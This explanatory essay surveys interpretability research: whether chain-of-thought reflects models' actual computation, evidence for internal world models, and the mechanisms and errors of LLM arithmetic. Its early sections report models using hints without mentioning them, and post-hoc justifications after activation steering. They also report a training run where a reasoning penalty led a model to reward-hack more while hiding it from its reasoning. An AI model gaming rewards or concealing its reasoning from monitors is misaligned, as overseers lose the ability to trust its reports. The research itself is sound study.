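Sometimes a model has settled on an answer well before its written reasoning reaches one. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from activations partway through the reasoning. On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probes could often do this long before another language model could tell from the text. Stopping as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens with similar accuracy, but it saved only 30% on the harder GPQA questions. On those harder questions, the predictions from DeepSeek-R1's activations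 and from its text improved at nearly the same rate as the reasoning progressed, which suggests that the written steps helped produce the answer. The two rates were less similar for GPT-OSS-120B.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how models decide whether to call an outside tool. A probe of the model's activations could sometimes predict the decision before the model had written any reasoning. When the team pushed the activations towards the opposite choice, the decision flipped in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. The model then often wrote reasoning that justified the new decision. A lender who read such a justification could not tell from it that someone had changed the decision by altering the activations.

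### When the steps are necessary

Most of the planted hints above are very easy to use. A model can follow a remark that the answer is C without writing anything, so it's not very surprising that models often don't mention the remark. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from METR, which evaluates AI models, therefore treats written reasoning as a scratchpad that is most informative when the model can't do the task without it.

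METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B mathematics problems that the models couldn't solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues needed work, such as counting the characters in a Latin phrase and adding 4,002. The models couldn't use the hardest clues without writing out their reasoning, and METR collected 21,272 runs with clues of this kind. A model plausibly hid both the steps and the fact that it had a clue in only three of these runs. A separate model that saw the problem and the response, but not the clue, detected 99.3% of the cases where a model had used one. It also correctly judged that no clue had been used in 96.2% of the runs without one. However, METR used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on clues, which may also have made them mention the clues more.

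The pattern holds for newer models. Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 60 questions each. When given a simple hint pointing to a wrong answer, the models chose that answer without mentioning the hint in their reasoning more often than they chose it when given no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points to 38 for GPT-5.5. For hints that required calculation, it was at most 5 points. Even when a model could have worked out a hint without writing down the steps, it usually wrote them down.

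Models differ in which tasks they can do without writing out the steps. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could use hints based on multiplying long numbers without doing so, while most of the other models couldn't. Using these hints required only the remainder after dividing the product by four, which depends on the last two digits of each number, so it was easier than computing the full product. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) found that some of the computation that affects frontier models' answers leaves no readable trace in their output. If more capable models can do more without writing, their written reasoning will be good evidence of how they reached an answer only on harder tasks.

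### When training rewards the look of the reasoning

A model's open reasoning about hard problems is partly a habit that training can change. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example from a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. The run penalized reward hacking, which means earning a reward through a shortcut the developers didn't intend, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The penalty also applied to the written reasoning.

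Over the run, signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, but terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so someone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the problem was going away. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46.

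Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the report on a similar run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, although the evidence comes from one small run. A lender might create the same problem by fine-tuning a model to give reasons that its compliance department likes. The postcode would disappear from the reasons but might still affect the decisions.

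### What the analyst can check

Suppose the model answers the growth question with "(92 − 80) / 80 = 15%". The analyst can find both revenues in the table, confirm that growth is relative to the earlier year, and redo the division. If every step is correct, so is the answer, whether or not the network computed it that way. The same check shows that "13.0%" is wrong, even though it came with a description of the right method. The lender's model is harder to check, because no calculation links a missed payment to "Decline".

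A model's written calculation can be correct and still omit something that influenced the answer. Suppose the table has two revenue rows, one from before an accounting change and one from after, and the prompt includes a remark that the chief executive hopes for strong growth. The model picks the row that gives 15%, and every step it shows is correct. The analyst can't tell from those steps whether the remark influenced the choice of row. Deleting the remark and asking again would test for that influence, but the analyst still couldn't tell from the steps whether there were others.

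## Do language models work without a model of what they describe?

A spreadsheet would show the analyst the formula behind the growth figure, but a language model contains no such formula. Critics often put this by saying that it works "without a model", but they can mean at least three different things:

1. It has no explicit model, such as a formula, a map or a list of rules, that a person can open and read.
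2. It has no world model, which is an internal representation of the state and rules of a situation that the network uses to predict what happens next.
3. Its words have no grounding, which is a link from words to the things they stand for.

Every LLM lacks an explicit model by construction, because training produces billions of unlabelled numbers. Experiments can test whether networks build world models. Grounding, the connection between words and the things they refer to, is mostly a philosophical question. A system can have one of these without another. A spreadsheet with a "revenue" cell has an explicit model, but nothing connects that cell to actual money.

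An LLM can write an explicit model on request, but the user has to check it. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), five LLMs, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote runnable models of games. Of the 134 game models that passed basic validity checks, only 28 matched the reference version exactly, mostly because the LLMs had added structure. Some of these mismatches are probably harmless, since a game can have several reasonable formal descriptions.

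### Decoding and editing an Othello board

The best-known evidence for a world model comes from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million randomly generated games. The network was given each game only as a list of squares, without the rules or any image of the board.

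In new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the team removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data.

They then trained a probe to read the board from the network's activations. It misjudged whether a square was empty, black or white 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. Because a probe can find information that the network doesn't use, they also edited the activations:

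1. Choose a square, such as E6, that the probe reads as white.
2. Adjust the activations until the probe reads it as black.
3. Let the network finish its computation.
4. Compare its predicted moves with the moves that are legal on the altered board.

Judged against the altered board, the original predictions averaged 2.68 errors, and those made after the edit averaged 0.12. For boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06, which is especially convincing because the network can't have seen those positions in training.

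When Li and colleagues tried to read the board from the network with the simplest kind of probe, error rates were above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed why. The network encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, and a simple probe trained on that distinction works well. So a probe's failure may only mean that researchers tested for the wrong feature.

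In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and concluded that all of them had learned the board layout.

These results undermine the inference in premise 2. Othello-GPT produces moves from learned statistics, as premise 1 describes, and it still has a world model that affects its moves. The results don't show that a chatbot has a similar model of a company's accounts. An Othello board has 64 squares and the list of moves completely determines its state, whereas text about companies is incomplete and sometimes contradictory.

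### Programs that steer a robot

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, ran a similar study with something closer to ordinary text. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on 500,000 short programs in Karel, a teaching language whose instructions move a robot around a grid. Before each program, the training text showed five starting grids and the final grids the program produced from them, but never the grids in between. By the end of training, 92.4% of the programs the model wrote for new pairs of grids were correct.

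At each step, probes could partly recover the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. The most powerful probe scored 82.3% on a combined measure. But the activations might have contained only a list of the instructions so far, and the probe might have learned to work out the robot's movements from that list.

To test this, Jin and Rinard gave the instructions new meanings, so that "turnRight", for example, moved the robot forward. They then trained new probes on the same activations to track the robot under these meanings. If the activations held only a list of instructions, the new meanings should have been as easy to learn as the old ones. Instead, the score fell to 76.1% for the most powerful probe and from 79.1% to 66.7% for a simpler one. This suggests that the model itself represented some of what the program does. However, Jin and Rinard didn't edit the robot's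 position in the activations to see whether the model would write a different program, so there is less evidence than in Othello that the model uses this information.

### Why legal moves aren't enough

Suppose a version of Connect Four has seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, and the game continues until the board is full. A program that chooses columns at random contains no information about the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions because columns rarely fill up before the end.

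Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, use this example to show why a model can predict next tokens accurately with a bad world model or none at all. Many different states allow the same next move and differ only in which longer sequences of moves are legal. For example, a player can drop one disc in column 3 whether the column is empty or has one space left, but two discs fit only in the empty column. A test of single moves can't detect this difference.

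Their own standard covers whole continuations. Let $q(s)$ be the state that a sequence $s$ leads to, $L(q)$ the set of all legal continuations from state $q$, and $L_m(s)$ the set of continuations that the model allows after $s$. The model has fully recovered the world if

$$L_m(s)=L(q(s))\quad\text{for every valid } s$$

This equation holds if a model always allows exactly the right set of next tokens, but it may fail badly if the model is right only 99.9% of the time, because the rare errors may fall where states differ. Vafa and colleagues therefore test whether the model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. They also test whether, when two sequences lead to different states, the model allows the continuations that are legal from only one state after the sequence that leads there and rejects them after the other.

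They applied these tests to networks trained on turn-by-turn directions for trips in Manhattan. The trips followed the shortest routes, the shortest routes under simulated traffic, or random walks through the streets.

| Training routes | Top predicted turn is legal | Probe finds current intersection | Same-state test | Share of true differences detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | About 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
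| Shortest, with traffic | About 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | About 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The shortest-route network's low score in the last column is a bit unfair, since the network learned to avoid legal turns that waste time. But this doesn't explain its 10% score on the same-state test, because the best remaining route from an intersection doesn't depend on how the taxi got there.

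The difference mattered when the researchers forced detours. The shortest-route network's trips were valid 99% of the time without detours, but only about two-thirds of the time when each turn had a 1% chance of a detour. The random-walk network still produced valid trips 97% of the time when half of its turns were random detours.

The study's most striking picture is a street map reconstructed from the random-walk network's directions, with impossible streets that pass over other streets. Yet that network handled detours best. So a system with an incoherent map may still be useful, and the picture alone is weak evidence of how often it will fail.

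*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) makes the common argument that LLMs learn from passive text which things occur together, $P(Y\mid X)$, but not what happens when someone intervenes. Forced detours are interventions, and the random-walk network handled most of them after learning only from recorded sequences. Its training data were unusually helpful, though, because random turns work like a randomised experiment. Human writing mostly records what people chose to do, which is more like the shortest routes.

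Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello when they tested Li's networks. The one trained on random games did well, but one trained on championship games failed to group together most openings that led to the same board.

### Good orbits, wrong forces

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that applies to much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also go from describing them to learning the law that explains them. They trained a 109-million-parameter network on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

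They then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this is

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have needed few examples, but its forces were poor. The researchers used software to search for a formula that fitted its predictions, and they got a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't even include distance. Formula-search software returns something for almost any data, so these formulas probably mean that no simple law fits the predictions, not that the network computes nested cosines.

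The same paper suggests that networks trained on Othello sometimes track only enough of the board to work out the legal moves. When the team trained networks to output the whole board, the boards they produced were often wrong but still had the right set of legal moves. This is compatible with the accuracy of Li's probe. If a probe gets 1.7% of squares wrong and its errors are independent, it gets all 64 squares right only about a third of the time.

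Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the orbit failure partly to how the coordinates were turned into tokens. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. At the start of training, the network represented neighbouring bins as no more alike than distant ones, and it never learned an accurate map of space. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary decimal coordinates and added noise during training to make the network more robust.

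They also varied how many past positions the network could see. Two are enough for Newton's method, because over a short time step $\Delta t$ the next position is approximately

$$\mathbf r_{t+1}\approx 2\mathbf r_t-\mathbf r_{t-1}-(\Delta t)^2\,GM\,\frac{\mathbf r_t}{\lVert\mathbf r_t\rVert^3}$$

where $M$ is the sun's mass. With two positions, probes recovered the force almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.999). With 100 positions, they recovered the force less well (about 0.9), but they recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (0.998). The networks that saw more positions also predicted orbits more accurately.

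So a network that gets forces wrong may still have a world model, but one closer to Kepler's than to Newton's. Such a model would be good enough to predict ordinary orbits but not forces. Liu and colleagues used simpler solar systems and didn't edit the activations, so they haven't shown that Vafa's original network worked this way.

### What large models add

All the networks above learned from one narrow kind of data. Vafa and colleagues' 2024 study also tested eight general-purpose LLMs, none of them reasoning models, on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the full arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it passed the same-state test only 21% of the time. The best model on that test, Qwen 1.5 110B, passed 53% of the time.

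Results from 2026 are better but uneven. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts problems by the mathematical structure of the changes a model must track. Frontier models did well on simpler kinds, such as remembering the latest value of a setting. On harder kinds, such as following the order of cups through a long series of swaps, their accuracy fell to chance on inputs between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens long. Scores for pretrained models also depended heavily on how the problem was written, so failure in one format is weak evidence that a model can't track the state at all.

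Negative results can also become outdated quickly. In 2023, Kim and Schuster found that text-only models with up to 175 billion parameters couldn't keep track of objects moved between boxes. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) reports this ability in models with fewer than a billion parameters, and better-than-human performance on naturalistic stories.

A model may also represent a situation but be unable to use that representation for a new task. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tests this with sequences of words produced by a random walk through a hidden layout, such as a line. The model has to infer the layout and solve a different problem that depends on it. Frontier reasoning models did better than most open-weight models, especially on lines, but didn't fully solve the task. Extra information about the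 layout improved their results. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports that a few worked examples can lead LLMs to use such layouts.

Outside researchers usually can't see the activations of the strongest commercial models, so they can't repeat the Othello edit on them. For frontier models, the hidden-layout study had to rely on the models' own descriptions of the layout. A developer can make such edits, as Anthropic did with the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but that experiment concerned a stored fact, not a situation that changes as the text goes on.

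In Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, the philosopher Ben Levinstein says he thinks LLMs have partial models of some parts of the world, which work alongside shallower rules of thumb. This seems the best reading of the evidence. On this view, asking whether an LLM has "a world model" is too general. The analyst needs to know whether it keeps track of which revenue belongs to which year, and knowing whether it models Othello or orbits doesn't settle that.

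### Words and the things they stand for

Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary can look up one word, then the words in its definition, and so on forever without learning what any of them refers to. Harnad proposed grounding some words in perception and building others out of them, so that a person who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a description.

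Shanahan applies this to LLMs, whose symbols are grounded only indirectly, through the people who wrote the training text. A bare model only predicts likely words, as in the Moon example, and cannot compare them with anything outside the text. Shanahan's argument applies most strictly to the bare model. He allows that talk of belief makes more sense for a larger system that can consult sources or act in the world, but he is cautious even then. In SayCan, a 2022 system, a language model suggested actions such as finding a sponge, while a separate module used a robot's sensors to judge which actions were possible. The language model had still learned language from text alone.

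Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, deny that LLMs perform abductive inference, which means reasoning from an observation to a likely cause. Someone who comes home to a wet lawn and concludes that it rained is reasoning abductively. An LLM asked why Bob is unconscious beside a spilt cup of coffee may generate explanations, such as that he slipped or fainted, and rank one as more plausible. Floridi and colleagues argue that this only reproduces the form of human explanations, because the model doesn't test its own explanations against reality.

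They answer several objections. One is that LLMs sometimes beat people on reasoning tests. They reply that the models may have seen many similar problems and can fail when the format changes, a prediction that further tests can check. Another is that LLMs couldn't imitate abduction without causal knowledge. They answer that text contains so many statements about causes that learned associations are often enough to mimic causal reasoning. In saying so, they concede quite a lot to anyone who cares mainly about whether the answers are right.

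Two parts of their case look weak. They say language models generate text without reference to an external world model, but Othello-GPT's output was just as statistical, and its moves depended on an internal representation of the board. They also attribute progress across the GPT series to scale and broader training data, which leaves out the reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers.

Their point about verification is stronger. A model with no outside source can't find out whether Bob slipped. They add that connecting the model to systems that can check its answers only proves their point. That is true if the question is about the model alone, but a hospital or a lender would rely on the whole system.

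Grounding matters less for calculation. As Shanahan notes, logic doesn't depend on what the words refer to. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky. In the same way, a rise from 80 to 92 is 15% whether the numbers stand for dollars or sheep. An LLM that gets this wrong has made an arithmetic mistake, and adding a camera or a robot arm wouldn't fix it. An analyst using either an LLM or a spreadsheet still has to check the company's accounts to confirm that it earned $80 million in 2024, because the table alone can't establish that.

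## How does a language model add and multiply, and why does it make mistakes?

Suppose the analyst asks for a simpler calculation than a growth rate, such as the total of two regional sales figures. If the figures are $147 million and $255 million, the answer is $402 million. Before the network can add them, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, and not all tokenizers split numbers the same way. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models and the early Llama models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's latest open models have a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits.

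| Tokenizer | Tokens the network reads | Tokens it writes |
|---|---|---|
| One digit per token | 1, 4, 7, +, 2, 5, 5, = | 4, then 0, then 2 |
| Up to three digits per token | 147, +, 255, = | 402 |

In the second row, "402" is a single entry in the vocabulary, with nothing to show that it consists of a 4, a 0 and a 2. The network has to learn that from its training text. It also has to determine all three digits in one pass through its layers, whereas the network in the first row does this in three.

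In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) tried to separate the effect of the number format a network reads from the effect of the format it writes. They trained small networks on three-digit addition, with the digits reversed so that the units came first. Some networks read single digits and wrote whole numbers, and others did the opposite. Networks that wrote single digits learned quickly and reliably, whichever format they read. Networks that wrote whole numbers often failed to learn the task fully. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the output format drives the difference. The input format may matter too, because among networks that wrote whole numbers, the best that read single digits got 98.9% of sums right, against 85.3% for the best that read whole numbers.

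Of 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning that the same team surveyed, only 11 mentioned how the tested models split numbers into tokens. When one model beats another at arithmetic, the tokenizer may be part of the reason.

### When the groups don't line up

Numbers longer than three digits cause a further problem for tokenizers that form groups of three from the left. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, give this example:

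| Number | Groups from the left | Groups when the number has commas |
|---|---|---|
| 8302080 | 830, 208, 0 | 8, 302, 080 |
| 3529456 | 352, 945, 6 | 3, 529, 456 |
| Sum: 11831536 | 118, 315, 36 | 11, 831, 536 |

In the middle column, 830 and 352 are in units of ten thousand, but 118 is in units of a hundred thousand, so the network can't add the first tokens of the two numbers to get the first token of the answer. When the numbers are written with commas, every group of digits lines up by place value.

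Adding commas raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4 (March 2023 versions). Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well, so familiarity with commas alone doesn't explain the improvement. When the answer had more digits than either number, as it does here, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of the sums right without commas. Nearly all of its wrong answers had the first three digits right but the fourth digit, where the second token begins, wrong.

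### Carrying from left to right

Children learn to add from the units column leftwards, but a language model writes the leftmost digit first. In 147 + 255, the hundreds digits add up to 3. But the units column makes 12 and carries 1 to the tens column, which then makes 10 and carries 1 to the hundreds, so the first digit of the answer is 4. A model that writes single digits therefore has to account for the units before it writes anything.

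Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) argue in *The Lookahead Limitation* that models look only one column ahead when they add. This is enough to find the hundreds digit of 147 + 293, because the tens digits add up to 13 and produce a carry regardless of the units. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the carry depends on the units and a one-column rule can't determine it.

They tested this on Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B. Two digits can have 19 different sums, from 0 to 18, and the model has to guess only when the sum is 9. They therefore predicted that a model would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time. Gemma scored 97.1% or 98.0%, depending on the prompt, and Mistral 94.6% or 97.5%. But they treated all 19 sums as equally likely, and 9 is the most common, since it comes from 10 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. Counting pairs gives a prediction of 95%, which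 fits Gemma less well.

Better evidence comes from five sets of 100 sums, sorted by how the carries fall. Gemma and Mistral had trouble with the first digit mainly when the tens digits added up to 9. Just before the models wrote that digit, probes could read the units digit of the answer from their activations less than 24% of the time. The rule also explains why longer lists of numbers are harder to add. With four numbers, 9 of the 37 possible column sums are ambiguous, compared with 1 of 19 with two numbers.

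### Dials inside the network

To see how a network gets from "147" and "255" to scores for the next token, researchers have mostly studied smaller sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, on every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models' activations for a number $a$ roughly follow

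$$h(a)=C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top}$$

where the periods $T$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and $C$ is a matrix fitted to the model. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a dial that comes full circle every $T$ steps. The plain $a$ adds a straight line, and a circle stretched along a line is a helix.

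Addition then works like turning a dial. One example is 36 + 59. On the dial with period 10, each step is 36 degrees, so 36 sits at 216° and 59 at 324°. They add up to 540°, which is the same position as 180°, where all numbers ending in 5 sit. The dial with period 100 can distinguish 95 from 85, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so a small disturbance could turn 95 into 96. Neighbours are much easier to tell apart on the dials with shorter periods.

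Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the models' activations with values from the fitted helix, using nine terms in place of thousands of numbers. The replacements kept most of the activations' effect on the answer (7.2 on their scale, against 8.3 for the originals). For multiplying by 1.5, the helix kept only 5.2 out of 7.9 and did worse than a generic compression of the same size, so the models must also use something other than the helix for that task.

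Similar dials appear in other models. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that a simple probe of GPT-2's number tokens recovered the remainder after dividing by 2, 5 or 10 almost perfectly, but did no better than chance with 3 or 7. That makes sense for a model that learned numbers from decimal text. The tokenizer matters too. In a test on six-digit sums, a network with three-digit tokens developed these patterns, but one with a single token for most six-digit numbers didn't.

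### Digit circuits and rules of thumb

Even a model that writes "578" as one token seems to work out each digit separately. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for neurons whose activity depended on the units, tens or hundreds digits. They ran two sums, 347 + 231 = 578 and 261 + 512 = 773, and copied the activity of the units neurons from the second sum into the first. The model's answer to the first sum changed from 578 to 573, taking only its units digit from the second sum's answer.

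Copying the units neurons produced the intended answer in only 51% of tests on Llama 3 8B and 24% on the larger Llama 3 70B. The main tests also used only sums without carries, where the digits are independent.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes a messier process. When Llama3-8B calculates 226 − 68, one neuron responds to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to different patterns, such as an operand in a certain range, and 158 gets the highest score because several of these rules raise its score. The paper's term for this is a "bag of heuristics". About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of each layer, were enough to get most answers right, and an automated method matched 91% of the most important neurons to a recognisable rule.

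They take this as evidence against a single general algorithm, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe one. The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, because a neuron that responds to answers ending in 5 is a rule of thumb but could also be the part of the network that detects one position on the ten-step dial.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mixture in a larger commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, when it adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the size of the answer, here as roughly 92. A second path works out the last digit, which is 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Combining the two results gives 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

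When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the part of the computation that the researchers could trace worked differently. Anthropic suggests that the model learned its explanation from people's writing but had to develop its own method of adding.

### Ten thousand long sums

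The sums so far have been short, and current models rarely get those wrong. In *AI-rithmetic*, a Google study from February 2026, Bie, Dick and colleagues tested models on adding numbers from 1 to 100 digits long. For each length, they generated 100 random pairs of numbers of that length and asked each model to write just the sum. They marked generously, counting a response that contained several numbers as correct if any of them was right.

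Every model without code execution became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution did far better because it usually wrote a short Python program to do the calculation. Its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from copying the result incorrectly.

Two kinds of mistake explain most of the wrong answers. One is misalignment, where the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. The correct sum of 555555 and 123456 is 679011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives

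$$5555550+123456=5679006$$

The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched a shifted sum like this one. Such a match is very unlikely by chance.

The other mistake is getting the carry wrong when the units add up to about 10. In 11 + 19, the units make exactly 10, so the tens digit should go up by one. A model that misses the carry answers 20 instead of 30. In 10 + 19, the units make only 9, and a model that carries anyway answers 39 instead of 29.

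| Model | Digits per token | Mistakes that fit one of the two kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Up to 3 | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | Up to 3 | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | Up to 3 | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 55.6% |

The developers haven't published all of these tokenizers, so the researchers inferred Claude's and Gemini's, partly from the token counts that each company's software reports for numbers. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were borderline carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's came from misaligning the numbers.

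The tokenizer clearly affected the errors. When Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o misaligned two numbers, they most often shifted one by three places, the length of a full token. The Gemini and Gemma models usually shifted by one. GPT-5 was also more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, because its tokenizer then splits both numbers into three-digit tokens with no shorter one left over. But models with single-digit tokens misaligned numbers more often overall, so long tokens as such are not to blame. The problem may be mixing tokens of different lengths.

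Borderline carries behave more like independent accidents. If a model gets each one wrong with probability $p$, it gets a sum with $n$ of them right with probability

$$P(\text{correct})=(1-p)^n$$

About a fifth of columns are borderline, so a 100-digit sum typically has 20 borderline carries and a sum of about 350 digits has 70. With $p$ = 1%, a model gets the shorter sum right 82% of the time and the longer one only 49% of the time. To check the formula, Bie and colleagues took sums with exactly 15 borderline carries and counted how many each model handled correctly before its first mistake. The counts matched the formula well for Gemma 3 27B and less well for some other models, which made fewer mistakes at the last borderline carry than the formula predicts.

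The formula's results for long calculations depend heavily on $p$. If $p$ falls to 0.1%, the same two sums come out right 98% and 93% of the time. The study includes no models newer than 2025, so its error rates probably overstate those of the best models at the end of 2026. It doesn't show how far $p$ has fallen since then, but in July 2026 frontier models still could not multiply five-digit numbers without written steps.

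### Why some carries are harder than others

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer an explanation of what goes wrong at a borderline carry. They studied Qwen3-4B, a small model with single-digit tokens, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. Their idea is that the network doesn't compute a carry as a whole number. It estimates a continuous quantity, which they call the carry potential, and then rounds it down. For the digit at position $p$,

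$$\Phi_p=\sum_{j\ge 1}\frac{r_{p+j}}{10^{j}}$$

where $r_{p+j}$ is the sum of the digits in the column $j$ places to the right. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units to 11. The potential for the hundreds digit is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1.

Now suppose that the network's estimate is slightly off, with random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. A small error can't turn 1.51 into a carry of 0 or 2, but it can easily push 1.02 below 1. If $\delta$ is the part of $\Phi$ after the decimal point, the chance of a wrong carry is

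$$P(\text{error})=Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right)+Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $Q(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. In the Qwen3-4B data, errors were rare when the potential was near a half and rose steeply near whole numbers. The formula fitted this pattern fairly well ($R^2$ = 0.80) with $\sigma$ of about 0.05. Here is what that value would imply for some short sums, although the noise in a real three-digit sum is likely to be lower:

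| Sum | Carry potential for the hundreds digit | Chance of a wrong carry |
|---|---|---|
| 147 + 293 | 1.3 + 0.10 = 1.40 | Almost 0 |
| 147 + 255 | 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02 | 34% |
| 256 + 142 | 0.9 + 0.08 = 0.98 | 34% |

These are the same cases where a one-column lookahead fails, and they are also the borderline carries in *AI-rithmetic*. When two numbers are added, a column sums to 9 or 10, including any carry it receives, exactly when the potential for the next digit lies between 0.9 and 1.1. So studies of six large models' answers and of one small model's activations point to the same weakness.

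The noise grew with the number of terms, from about 0.05 for three to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. At 0.25, even a potential of exactly 1.5 would lead to a wrong carry about 5% of the time.

Wen and colleagues also found a direction in the activations that corresponded to a larger carry. When they pushed the activations along it, the model wrote a different digit. A small push was enough in cases near a boundary, but cases far from any boundary needed a larger one.

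In another test, the researchers used probes to read the column sum and the carry potential from the activations, and overrode the model's digit when it fit neither. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%. Using the true carry instead of the estimated one raised it to 96.0%, so most of the remaining errors came from the carry estimates. The account doesn't cover every error. In a minority of cases the network seems to get the column sum wrong, and the first and last digits of an answer follow a different pattern.

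### Multiplication breaks the pattern

Long multiplication consists of many small products and additions, so the same account might apply. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested this in October 2026 on five small models with 16,991 multiplications, from 1-digit by 1-digit to 3-digit by 4-digit. The models worked without written steps or tools.

The account failed for two-digit multiplications in Qwen3.5-2B, where the best-fitting noise formula fit worse than a flat line ($R^2$ = −1.74). One likely reason is that carries are much larger in multiplication than in addition. In 99 × 99, the tens column adds up to 162, and the 8 carried from the units brings it to 170, so 17 is carried to the next column.

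When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit and the right one were both odd or both even 92.7% of the time. For example, 47 × 36 is 1,692, and a typical mistake would replace the 9 with another odd digit, such as 7 or 5. A wrong digit chosen at random would match the right one in this way only 44.4% of the time.

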